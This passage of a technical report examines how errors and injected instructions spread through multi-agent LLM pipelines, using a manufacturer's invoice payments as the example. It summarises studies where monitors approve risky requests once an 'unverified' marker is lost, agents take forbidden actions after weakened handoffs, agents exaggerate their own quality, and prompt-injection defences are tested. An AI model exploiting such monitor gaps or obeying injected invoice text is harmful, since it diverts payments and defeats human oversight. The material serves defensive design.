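Now suppose the approval agent also reads the faulty document, with a weight of 0.4. The difference in its input is 0.44 from the matching agent plus 0.4 × 0.5 from the document, or 0.64. Multiplying this by the agent's response of 0.7 gives 0.448. Reading the document makes the result worse because the document is faulty. If the document had been legible and the extraction agent had misread it, reading it would have given the approval agent a chance to find the mistake.

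### How well REPA predicts

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, using three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents. They measured how well it ranked the test conditions by the planted error's effect on the final answer. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. Direct regression, which predicts the final difference from the initial one in a single step, averaged 0.47.

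REPA predicted the size of the effect only slightly better than direct regression, with an average error of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25. The comparison also favours REPA, because REPA was given the point where each error entered, while the regression pooled errors planted in different places. The observer's instructions also gave it a hint by naming the planted error, although they said not to treat the name as evidence. The scores measure how much the text changed, so the manufacturer can't use them to tell how likely a wrong payment is.

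REPA also helped choose which agent to repair. The researchers disabled one or two agents by making them return a placeholder, which lowered accuracy to 0.17, and then let each repair method restore one agent. Restoring the agent REPA selected raised accuracy to 0.31, close to the intact system's 0.32. In a related test, REPA found the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most. But a missing answer is a much cruder fault than a misread digit, so REPA may do less well on invoices.

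In another test, with no planted errors, the researchers gave retrieved evidence to one agent chosen by REPA. Accuracy was an average of 19 percentage points higher than without retrieval, and token use rose by 16%. Giving the evidence to every agent used far more tokens and was clearly more accurate with one of the three models, but the results were close with the other two. This suggests that the manufacturer may get most of the benefit of giving every agent access to the supplier record by giving access to one well-chosen agent.

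Where the error entered had the largest effect in the experiments. When the researchers planted a factual error in the agents' shared source, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error and the others had the correct source, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

### An experiment where errors faded

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) asked chains of two or three agents to write about ten topics, including DNA, the Roman Empire and blockchain. Each agent saw the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split each answer into individual claims and scored the answer's level of hallucination, meaning plausible statements that are false or unsupported. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent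 to 0.272 for the last.

They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, deleted 11%, left 21% as unsupported as before and made 7% worse. In about 4% of cases, it distorted or removed a claim that had been true.

Some of the improvement probably came from switching models along the chain. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote third in the main experiment. In a separate test of different orders, chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it wrote first. A little over half of the reduction remains when GPT-5.3 writes last, so working from earlier answers seems to have helped.

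Hallucination scores fell, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single model that could look up reference documents reached about 0.80 or more. Agents can lower the hallucination score by making claims vaguer or leaving them out, which also removes some true details. Vaguer claims wouldn't help with an invoice, because the payment agent needs an exact account number.

The scoring method would also handle misread digits poorly, because part of it measures how similar a claim is in meaning to a verified fact, and a sentence with one wrong digit is very similar to the correct one.

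### Experiments where errors survived or spread

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) gave later agents much less to work with, because each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's text. A researcher agent took figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report, and a reviewer checked it for consistency. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher agent's output, most of them off by 15% to 40%, and 60.7% survived to the final report.

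Singh and Pawar illustrate how such an error can grow. A wrong figure for Boeing's cost of goods leads the analyst to calculate a false 8.3% increase, which the writer then attributes to disrupted supply chains. The 60.7% probably understates this kind of growth, because the measure appears to count wrong figures that are still in the text but not the conclusions that agents drew from them.

The errors also became harder to recognise. Without access to the filings, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of them in the researcher agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report.

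A program that compared every handoff with reference data reduced the share of errors that survived to 16.2%. The check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the errors, and the two later checks raised the total to only 76.9%, because they used the same method and mostly missed the same errors. When the program ran only after the last agent, 58.4% survived. Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check runs matters more than whether there is one. But in their test, no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it flagged, so it had little chance of reducing the share that survived. At the manufacturer, a check just before payment could still stop the transfer.

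The program's reference data included the correct original figures, which a company wouldn't normally have. For some fields, the manufacturer can use its purchase order and supplier record instead.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how a single false claim spreads among agents that reuse each other's messages over several rounds. In their model, β is the probability that an agent adopts the claim from another agent that holds it, and δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round. If an agent hears from only one other, its probability of holding the claim after the next round is (1 − δ)s + (1 − s)βr, where s is its current probability and r is the sender's.

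In a layered chain, the fitted values were β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, so agents usually adopted the claim and almost never dropped it. By the end, the claim had reached 92% of the agents. In a decentralised network, β was 0.37, but the claim still reached 98%, presumably because agents received it from several others and more than once.

The researchers also derive a condition for early growth, β × ρ > δ, where ρ, the spectral radius, is calculated from the pattern of which agents read which others. In a chain where messages only move forward, ρ is zero, so the condition predicts no runaway growth. But an error can still reach the end. If each handoff passed it on with probability 0.92, it would survive four handoffs about 72% of the time.

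### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to disagree, but they tested different errors under different conditions.

| Error | What later agents could read | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong financial figures planted after the first agent | Only the previous agent's text | 60.7% survived to the final report |
| One false claim planted in a layered chain | Messages that other agents kept repeating | Reached 92% of agents |
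| Factual error planted in the shared source | The same faulty source | Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points |
| Factual error given to one agent | The correct source, for agents that received it | Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points |
| Models' own hallucinations about general topics | The question and all earlier answers | Score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 |

Access to an independent source probably explains much of the difference. Other agents still had correct information in the experiments with smaller losses, while later agents in the financial reports had only the false figure and what earlier agents had derived from it. But access alone isn't enough, because agents sometimes ignore contrary evidence they have been given.

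A model can also use its own knowledge as a source. LLaMA probably learned in training what photosynthesis produces, so it can correct an earlier agent's mistake about it without looking anything up. But no model has reliably learned a particular supplier's account number, so the improvement that Jamshidi and colleagues observed is unlikely to extend to such numbers.

Whether an error grows also depends on the task. An agent that writes a report can use one wrong figure in calculations, explanations and recommendations, each of which can carry the error further, while an agent that copies a field has fewer chances to make it worse. The studies also measure different things. A chain can lower its average hallucination score while one dangerous error remains, and a wrong figure can disappear from a report while the conclusion based on it stays.

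In REPA's terms, an agent that copies the manufacturer's misread account number has a response of 1, so the error neither grows nor shrinks between extraction and approval.

### Estimating inherited risk

A handoff can correct an error as well as pass it on, so a company might want a separate estimate for each handoff. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called IE-Prop. It uses the sender's message and the receiver's response to estimate two effects on the receiver's risk of error, one if the sender was right and one if it was wrong. The second effect can lower the risk, for example when the receiver appears to have noticed the mistake.

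IE-Prop runs without information on whether the sender was right, so it weights the two effects by the sender's estimated risk of being wrong. It adds the weighted average to the receiver's own risk score, which is in log-odds, where zero means a 50% risk. Suppose the receiver's own score is −2, a risk of about 12%, and the interaction changes it by −0.5 if the sender was right and by +1.5 if it was wrong. If the sender has a 30% risk of being wrong, the average change is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.1, and the receiver's risk becomes 13%. If the sender's risk is 80%, the average change is 1.1 and the receiver's risk becomes 29%. The method repeats this calculation at each handoff, so risk from early agents can reach the end of the chain.

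Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on mathematical, medical and general questions with small Qwen3 models. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen right one; a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. IE-Prop scored about 0.05 higher on average than a method that used only the receiver's output. In sequential chains, carrying forward the estimated risk from earlier agents raised the score from 0.631 to 0.655.

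A score of 0.655 is too low to rely on when deciding which payments to release, though the method might help staff choose which invoices to check first. The method also can't make an estimate until the receiver responds, and the researchers used it only on completed runs. The manufacturer could in principle run it after approval and before payment, but it would first need to train the method's models on past runs labelled right or wrong.

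### When an error enters the supplier record

At the manufacturer, a misread account number does the most lasting damage if an agent writes it to the supplier record, because the record can carry the error over to later invoices. If a later agent checks new invoices against that record, it will reject the supplier's correct account number and accept the wrong one. The error would then affect every future payment to that supplier until someone corrected the record.

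## Why do later agents miss an earlier agent's mistake?

Later agents often have the information to catch a mistake but don't use it. In a study of 95 failed runs, 72% contained evidence against the error before failing, and agents hardly ever acted on it. Handoffs add to the problem because agents tend to pass on a claim without the warning that nobody has checked it. Telling the last agent to distrust unverified claims helps only with some models. Recording the verification status in a separate field is more promising, but researchers have tested only parts of the idea, and a language model can also lose the field when copying it.

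### Evidence that no agent used

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from two public collections, covering six multi-agent systems. The tasks were general questions and programming rather than invoice processing, and no run changed anything in an outside system, as a payment would. For each run, the researchers looked for the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure.

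The median fault entered 18% of the way through a run. The most common faults were wrong decisions made despite adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as a lookup result that an agent had made up. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents did not act on that evidence in 60 of these runs (88%). In 41 of the 60, an agent had received the evidence but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent mentioned it and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in seven runs, but those runs still failed.

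An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses removed the whole error, and only four removed part of it. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back. The same would happen if the manufacturer repeated the approval step but left the wrong account number in the record.

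The study sampled only failed runs. When an agent notices an error and fixes it, the run usually succeeds and is left out. The study therefore can't show how often agents catch mistakes, and it isn't surprising that no response fully worked. The 72% figure is more informative because it suggests that most of these failures didn't come from missing information.

The researchers had Claude, a language model, annotate the runs using a written protocol with 38 fields, with a separate instance reading each run in full. Claude had to tie every step it named to a place in the record, so readers can check the results, but the researchers didn't measure its agreement with human annotators. They did have human labels for the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and the step where Claude said the fault began was within one step of the label in 59% of them. That supports the finding that faults enter early,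 but the labels don't cover whether an agent ignored evidence. Claude also knew how each run ended, so it may have seen contradictions that were less obvious during the run.

About 16 of the 95 runs ended for an unrelated reason. The model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the test software printed an answer that no agent had given. An agent might have used the evidence if those runs had continued.

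*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a similar result from a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

### A wrong message can replace a right answer

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether an agent uncritically accepts another agent's message in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One agent drafted an answer and sent it to a second, which also had the documents or database description it needed to answer alone. They ran the second agent with and without the message and kept everything else the same. They used five sets of tasks and tried five models as the second agent.

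Reading the first agent's message turned 297 of the receiver's 2,667 correct answers into wrong ones, or 11.1%. The rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and task. The 2,667 answers seem to include cases where the message was right, so the rate for wrong messages alone is probably higher than 11.1%. On one set of database queries, the first agent was wrong 92 times. The receiver got 17 of those right on its own, but only six after reading the message. In an audit of 82 answers that had changed from right to wrong, 77 repeated the first agent's specific mistake.

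The receiving agents had often looked at the evidence. Two stronger models cited the right passage in their written reasoning and then adopted the wrong answer.

Several obvious remedies failed. Labelling the message "unverified tool output" made no detectable difference. Telling the receiver to put the evidence first did not solve the problem, nor did having it answer before it saw the message. Pointing to the exact location of the error worked best, but a company that knows the location can correct the error itself. Removing every message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points when the first agent was right.

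This limits what the manufacturer gains by letting its approval agent read the supplier record. The agent could see the right account number there and still approve the one from the extraction agent. An ordinary program that compares the two numbers doesn't have this weakness.

### How a claim loses its doubt

Suppose the supplier's email mentions a new bank account, and the intake agent writes, "The supplier says the new account was approved, not verified." The next agent shortens this to "The new account was approved." The shorter sentence omits who made the claim and that nobody checked it, so a reader at the manufacturer could easily assume the manufacturer had approved the account. No agent added anything false, and the second was summarising normally.

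*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a handoff can lose uncertainty even when nothing is summarized. An agent may have several plausible answers, but the handoff has room for only one, so structured fields can hide doubt as well as a paragraph can. On the bad scan, the extraction agent's model might find a 3 and an 8 almost equally likely. The account field holds a single number, which looks the same to later agents as one from a perfect scan.

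Reid and colleagues point out that ordinary language conveys confidence and uncertainty poorly. In their invented example, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it won't fail immediately but can't carry a full load. A communications agent then announces that the power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.

A warning can also stay in the text but be presented as optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a reviewing agent had correctly found that a required approval was missing. A model then wrote a handoff for the agent that would act. When the handoff left the approval for someone later to resolve, the requirement no longer read as binding in 77% of cases, and the acting agent chose a forbidden action in 61%. No agent did so when the handoff kept the original finding intact. In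 one example, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality.

The test used invented office tasks and fairly recent models, and the results varied widely. Across all the handoffs, GPT-5.4 mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 58% of cases when it reasoned first. The acting agent was also instructed that a mere caveat shouldn't block an action. The test is therefore better evidence of how handoffs change a requirement than of how an agent would judge a weakened one.

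Shortening the record can also change a verifier's verdict. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026), a verifier's judgment failed to carry over 17% to 24% of the time when about a quarter of the evidence was hidden and 21% to 31% of the time when three quarters was hidden, depending on the model and benchmark.

### The same request with four notes

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured how the lost warning affects a final decision. The deciding agent was a monitor, a model that reads a request and a short note, then approves or refuses the request. Hu wrote 40 risky requests, which would be acceptable with verified authorisation, and 16 safe ones that a monitor should approve. One risky request was to approve a $9,800 supplier invoice with no matching purchase order.

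Each request came with one of four notes. The table gives the approval rates for the risky requests on five of the eleven monitors.

| Note | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No claim of authorisation | 24.3% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 39.5% | 91.7% |
| An agent claims authorisation, marked "unverified" | 5.2% | 8.9% | 48.0% | 6.0% | 100% |
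| The action is authorised, with no marker | 60.1% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| The action is authorised, marked "verified" | 60.9% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the marker, these monitors approved a bare claim almost as often as a verified one. Five of the eleven monitors responded strongly to the marker. Most of the other six, including Mistral 7B, approved more than half of the risky requests even with the marker, so preserving it would have protected them much less.

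Removing the marker also removed the mention of the agent that made the claim, so the change reflects both removals. Nine of the monitors were open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far larger and may behave differently.

### What the full chain did

Hu also tested whether agents lose the warning without an attack. Five models each summarised 12 marked claims, and five each compressed 50 into short notes for an agent's memory. Two stronger models judged whether the warning's meaning had survived, so a reworded warning counted as intact. The summarisers lost the warning in 10% to 13% of their outputs, depending on the judge, and nearly all of the losses came from the smallest model. The memory compressors lost it in 36% to 90% of theirs, depending on the model.

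A full chain then passed each request through a summariser, a memory compressor and a monitor.

| Monitor | Risky requests approved, marker intact | Risky requests approved, after the chain | Safe requests refused, marker intact | Safe requests refused, after the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

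Approvals of risky requests rose to 57–81% without the marker, but monitors that saw it also refused about half or more of the safe requests. The marker made them more likely to refuse any request without helping them tell risky requests from safe ones. At the manufacturer, this could delay ordinary invoices along with the fraudulent one.

The lost marker explains only part of the rise in approvals. When Hu put the marker back at the end of notes that had lost it, approvals fell by only 15 to 27 percentage points. The chain had also changed the length and tone of the notes. It used the summariser that lost the status most often. With a better one, the warning's wording survived 98% of the time, yet the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of risky requests. The better summariser often stated the authorisation first and moved the doubt to a separate sentence at the end, where it no longer clearly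 applied to the claim.

The starting rates also depend on wording. Qwen2.5 7B approved 4% of risky requests with the marker in this test but 49.5% in the four-note test. The 57–81% figure comes from small models and 40 handwritten risky requests, so it is not an estimate of what would happen at the manufacturer. The direction of the effect is more credible because it appeared on all three monitors.

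### Telling the last agent to be suspicious

Hu gave six monitors an extra instruction that authorisation counts only if someone has verified it. Losing the marker then no longer raised approvals with Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, but it raised approvals more than before with Qwen2.5 1.5B. Llama 3.1 8B began to refuse many safe requests, even when their authorisation was marked "verified".

The wording of the warning also mattered. An explicit warning in the note reduced approvals of risky requests to zero on three monitors, though Hu tested this wording only on risky requests. Naming the source was much less effective. Qwen2.5 14B approved 87% of risky requests when the note said the requester had reported the authorisation, compared with 16% when the note used the word "unverified".

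Sun and colleagues had more success by asking the acting agent to check for authorisation. This cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6% on handoffs that had already lost most of their force. But every case in that test lacked a required approval, so an agent that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

The "unverified tool output" label did not help in the experiment by Gong and colleagues, which seems to conflict with Hu's results, but the tasks were different. Gong's receiver was solving a problem and had a worked answer to read, while Hu's monitors were deciding whether to accept a claim of permission. The manufacturer's approval agent does some of both. Before relying on a warning in the agent's instructions, the company would have to test it on both genuine and false changes of bank account.

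### Has anyone tested a status field?

Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, where the monitor can read it directly. Hu didn't build such a system, but did test whether a status field survives one summariser. Llama 3.1 8B preserved the status in only 10% of summaries when it was in a field, but in all of them when it was an ordinary sentence. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the field, preserving the status in 85% to 88% of summaries, compared with 20% to 25% for the sentence. A field is not reliably safer than a sentence if a model has to rewrite it.

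*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested a longer chain of five agents, each of which wrote a summary for the next. The first agent received claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. When the agents received only text, 63% of claims still had their original meaning at the end if one model filled all five roles, and 31% if five different models did. When each claim came with its support status, source, evidence and history, the figures rose to 97% and 96%.

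The agents were less reliable at copying the record itself. When the same model filled every role, they copied it correctly 84% to 94% of the time, depending on the stage. In the mixed chain, the rate at one stage was only 65%. Cao and Dou compared each output with what that agent had received, so these rates don't show how many records survived the whole chain. If the losses were independent, about 60% would survive all five stages in the single-model chains. All five models were small, and no agent had to approve anything.

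Sun and colleagues ran the best test of how fields affect actions. They took 64 damaged handoffs and had a program add four fields stating that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. It was 7% when the program left out the stop field, but stayed at zero when any one of the other three was missing. Since the program added the fields just before the last agent read them, the test doesn't show whether they would have survived earlier handoffs.

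None of these experiments uses invoices or tests the complete design, in which a program carries the status past every model to a final decision on both legitimate and illegitimate requests. Dabirsiaghi's results offer some indirect support, because the coding agents that kept each message's author in a separate field never mistook a planted approval for the user's. Wang and colleagues also judged provenance to be the most direct control in 20 of their 95 runs, more than any other control. Their provenance rule, which stops agents from storing a claim without a source, would have rejected many of the fabrications. They based their judgement on reading the runs and didn't rerun them with the rule in place.

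### A record for the bank account

The manufacturer would have to design its own record. *Pramana* (2026) proposes a standard way for agents to back up their claims and reports that no protocol in active use has one. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, suggests a usable set of status values: unverified, self-verified, peer-verified, tool-verified and human-verified. The record below combines these values with the four facts that Sun and colleagues restored.

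| Field | Entry for the €12,480 invoice |
| --- | --- |
| Value | The account number on the invoice |
| Source of the value | Invoice PDF, page 1 |
| Claim about the value | "The new account was approved" |
| Source of the claim | The supplier's email |
| Verification status | Unverified |
| Evidence | None; the number differs from the supplier record |
| Payment | Stopped |
| Needed for release | Confirmation by phone, using the number in the supplier record |
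| Who can release it | The employee responsible for supplier records |
| Until then | Hold the invoice and notify accounts payable |
| History | Handled by intake, extraction, matching and approval; status unchanged |

The models can propose the value and the claim, but ordinary software should fill in everything else. An agent that could set its own status might mark a false number as verified, by mistake or because of an injected instruction. Relying on self-reported quality can also be harmful when assigning tasks to agents. In a simulation by Prakash where three of ten agents exaggerated their quality, choosing the agent with the highest self-reported score gave worse results than choosing at random.

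Every account number should start with the status "unverified". That way, the extraction agent doesn't have to notice that it misread a digit, and later agents don't have to remember that the number was in doubt. If the number matches the supplier record, a program can change the status to "tool-verified" and let the payment continue, so staff see only the exceptions. A "peer-verified" status shouldn't be enough to release a payment, because the second agent may have read the same false invoice or relied on the first agent's answer.

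## What makes a verifier independent of what it checks?

A verifier is independent of an agent if whatever misled the agent is unlikely to mislead the verifier. Using a separate conversation or a different model may help, but experiments give stronger support for having the verifier check the original evidence. With invoices, this is risky because an attacker may have written that evidence. A verifier that reads the invoice can catch a digit the agent misread, but hidden text in the invoice can also mislead it. Even a verifier that reads perfectly will confirm a false account number, because that number is on the invoice.

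If the manufacturer adds a verifier after its extraction agent, the manufacturer must decide five things: whether the verifier sees the extraction agent's reasoning, what evidence it reads, which model it runs on, whether it reads text written by outsiders, and whether the pipeline must follow its verdict. These choices are largely separate. For example, a verifier can run on a different model and still see only the extraction agent's own summary.

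### Hiding the first agent's reasoning

The simplest check is to ask the extraction agent, in the same conversation, whether its answer is right. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) cites earlier findings that such self-checking lowers accuracy when the model gets no outside feedback. A second agent that reads the first one's explanation can also be misled by it. In the experiment by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, agents sometimes dropped a correct answer after reading another agent's wrong one.

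*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that controls what each part of the check can see. One of its six model roles turns the record of an agent's run into a list of claims before any checking starts. Another writes the acceptance conditions from the task description and facts about the starting state. This second role never sees the agent's work or explanation, so the agent can't lower the standard by describing an easier task. The other roles challenge the conditions, propose checks, run them and review the results. An ordinary program then works out the verdict, and no model can award a pass.

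They tested the system on command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts at each. On 36 tasks some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, so the verifier's choice mattered. The system ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of them, compared with 24 for a verifier that used the same model to score the written record. The scoring rule may have favoured the system, because it could rank several attempts equal first and get credit if any of them had succeeded.

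The improvement also has two possible causes. The new system hid information from its roles, and it ran its own checks on the finished files instead of judging a written record. The researchers didn't test these changes separately. Both verifiers used the same model, so a change of model can't explain the gain.

A verifier that starts in a fresh session can still be inaccurate. In *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a separate model session wrote tests for an agent's work without seeing the real tests. Its verdicts matched the true outcome in 60.7% of 84 cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Around 43% of the work it passed was wrong.

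Hiding everything from the verifier may also remove useful information, such as an agent's note about which digit was smudged. The manufacturer could pass on the location of the account number and the agent's confidence in each character, but not the value it chose or its reasons. The verifier would then read the number itself, and a program would compare the two readings, so neither model's reasoning could sway the other's reading.

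### Returning to the original evidence

The approval agent sees the extracted fields but not the PDF. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* measures how this kind of missing information affects verdicts. The researchers had seven models judge records of agents' work, both in full and with some of the work hidden, and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong or disappeared.

The verifier lost 30.9% of its correct verdicts when it saw a delegated task and its result but not the work in between. It lost 31.0% when several steps appeared as one, and 20.3% when a marker replaced the earlier history. Restoring the hidden material recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. A second opinion on the same summary is a poor substitute for the original document. In a smaller test, asking again with the same shortened record recovered only 23% to 33% of lost verdicts, while the full record recovered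 74% to 83%.

The verifier's instructions affected how it failed. When several steps were shown as one, a verifier that answered directly changed 15.8% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones and gave no verdict in place of another 0.7%. For a verifier that first had to identify its evidence, the figures were 10.6% and 24.0%. The second verifier lost more correct verdicts in total, but it would suit the manufacturer better because an invoice without a verdict waits for a person, while a wrong verdict can release a payment.

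A check that only examines whether a record is well formed has similar limits. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of language models that converts written access rules into a formal map of permissions, which a program then checks. When the researchers planted faults to test the program, it caught 915 of 918 faults of the kinds it was built to find, but only 37.7% of 183 plausible ones that gave someone too much access.

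In most of the misses, a permission for a patient's ID number became a permission for the whole record, including the password and security question. The result was still a valid permission, and the program caught 11 of 120 such faults. An additional check searched the source sentence for a more specific term than the one in the map. It flagged 114 of the 120, along with 2% to 5% of the correct permissions.

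The first agent also shouldn't choose or create the evidence the verifier uses. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a verifier that passed all 42 of its own test cases but failed in use because the model it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems. Two of the six misses in the Agent-as-a-Verifier test happened because the verifier relied on files the agent had left behind. The manufacturer's verifier would have the same problem if it compared the invoice with a supplier record that the extraction agent had updated.

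### When two readers make the same mistake

A second reader helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose the extraction agent misreads the account number on 2% of 10,000 invoices, or 200. A second model reads each page separately, and a program stops the invoice if the two numbers differ. The number of errors that get through depends on how often the second model repeats the first one's mistake:

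| Share of the extraction agent's errors that the second reader repeats | Errors that pass | Errors that the comparison reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 4 | 196 |
| 40% | 80 | 120 |
| 100% | 200 | 0 |

The second reader can have the same overall accuracy in all three rows. If it misreads 200 invoices, as the first reader does, staff will see about 392 disagreements in the first row, 240 in the second and none in the third. A company that preferred the verifier with the fewest disagreements would therefore choose the third, which catches none of the first reader's errors.

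Two models that err independently should do at least as well as the first row, because they would usually misread a number in different ways. But two models' errors often share a cause, such as an illegible page or text from the same faulty parser. A parser seems to have caused most of the errors on converted clean invoices in the tests by Berghaus and colleagues. Two models that share a parser could come close to the bottom row, even if different companies made them.

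Researchers disagree about how much it helps to verify work with a different model. Yin argues that another language model's answer is external but not independent, because both models produce errors in the same way. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* describes a commercial system built on the opposite view, in which the reviewing agents run on a different provider's models from the writing agents. Yin's position seems too strict, since even a verifier that repeats 40% of the errors exposes the other 60%. But the opposite view needs a measurement of how often the models fail together.

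*Team of Rivals* cites an indirect measurement, a test of 78 cases in which requiring two models to agree raised precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, from 73.1% to 93.9%. Adding a third model raised it only to 95.6%. The second model cut the share of wrong answers by about three quarters, and the third cut the remainder by about a quarter, as expected if the models share the remaining errors. Agreement between the models, corrected for chance, was above 0.76 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. This figure includes agreement on correct answers, so it isn't the same measure as the repetition rate in the table. Sun and colleagues also cite a paper on shared errors, *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025).

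Repeating one method adds even less. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, three similar checks together caught about 77% of the errors, hardly more than the first check alone. Three equally good but independent checks would have caught about 98.5%.

The manufacturer can measure the repetition rate by having both models read old invoices whose account numbers it knows. It needs a large sample because the rate is calculated only from the invoices that the extraction agent misreads. If the agent misreads 2% of invoices, a sample of a thousand will contain about 20 errors. If the second model repeated eight of them, the estimate would be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%.

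### Reading the invoice or staying away from it

A verifier has to read the invoice to catch a misread digit, which may expose it to any hidden instruction that reached the extraction agent. That instruction may have been written to target both agents. Two recent defences handle this trade-off in opposite ways.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) keeps part of its check away from documents. A planner model reads only the user's request and the tool definitions, then lists the actions the request should require, each with a tool and its settings. The working agent reads documents, and a program compares each action the agent proposes with the planner's list. The program allows an action that matches the list exactly and blocks one that uses an unlisted tool. If the tool is listed but the settings differ, another model decides whether the difference is harmless, such as a date in a different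 format.

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier read the documents. At each step, the working agent predicts one to three tools it might use next. If its next action uses a different tool, the system looks for a passage that could have caused the change. It removes one passage at a time and measures the change in the log-probabilities of the chosen tool and an expected tool. For example, if removing a passage lowers the log-probability of the chosen tool, "forward email", by 2 and raises that of the expected tool, "record invoice", by 1, the passage's score is 2 + 1 = 3. The system sends any passage with a positive score to the verifier.

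If the tool was expected, ActGuard searches earlier results for the source of the action's settings, such as an address or an account number. The verifier then reads the request, the proposed action, the earlier results and the suspicious passages. When it finds an injection, the system masks only the injected passage and has the agent choose an action again.

| | PlanGuard | ActGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
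| What the check reads | Planner: the request and tool definitions. Second model: also the proposed action and the agent's reasoning | The request, the proposed action and earlier tool results, including untrusted text |
| Test | InjecAgent, 1,054 cases | AgentDyn, 560 attack cases |
| Working agent | DeepSeek-V3.2, told to obey commands in tool results | GPT-4o mini |
| Attack success without the defence | 72.8% | 51.07% |
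| Attack success with the defence | 0% | 2.14% |
| Effect on legitimate work | False alarms in 1.49% of harmless cases | Tasks completed under attack rose from 35.36% to 47.50% |

The two attack success rates come from different tests, so they don't show that PlanGuard is safer. PlanGuard's program also had a 0% attack success rate without the second model. The attacks in InjecAgent mostly require a tool that the user's request doesn't, so blocking unlisted tools is enough to stop them. The second model reduced false alarms from 27% to about 1% in one part of the test and from 38% to about 3% in the other.

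An invoice attack can use the same tool the company expects the agent to use. Gong and Deng acknowledge that if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, the planner can approve a payment but cannot determine the right account. At the manufacturer, the planner could never list the account in advance, so every payment would go to the second model. That model reads the working agent's reasoning, which the invoice may have influenced, so PlanGuard's isolation does not extend to the payments the manufacturer needs it to protect.

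Planning everything in advance also fails when later steps depend on what the agent finds. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that complete plans made at the start scored 10% to 16% without an attack and zero with one, while step-by-step predictions scored 54% to 72%. This limitation matters less for the manufacturer, whose five agents always work in the same order.

ActGuard handles settings better. On one group of tasks, attack success was 3.0% with the full system and 24.5% when the system didn't trace the source of an action's settings. But the verifier's instructions list an account number for paying a bill as an example of legitimate content, so a false account number in the usual place on an invoice would pass. Without this allowance, the agent couldn't pay any bill whose details arrived in a document.

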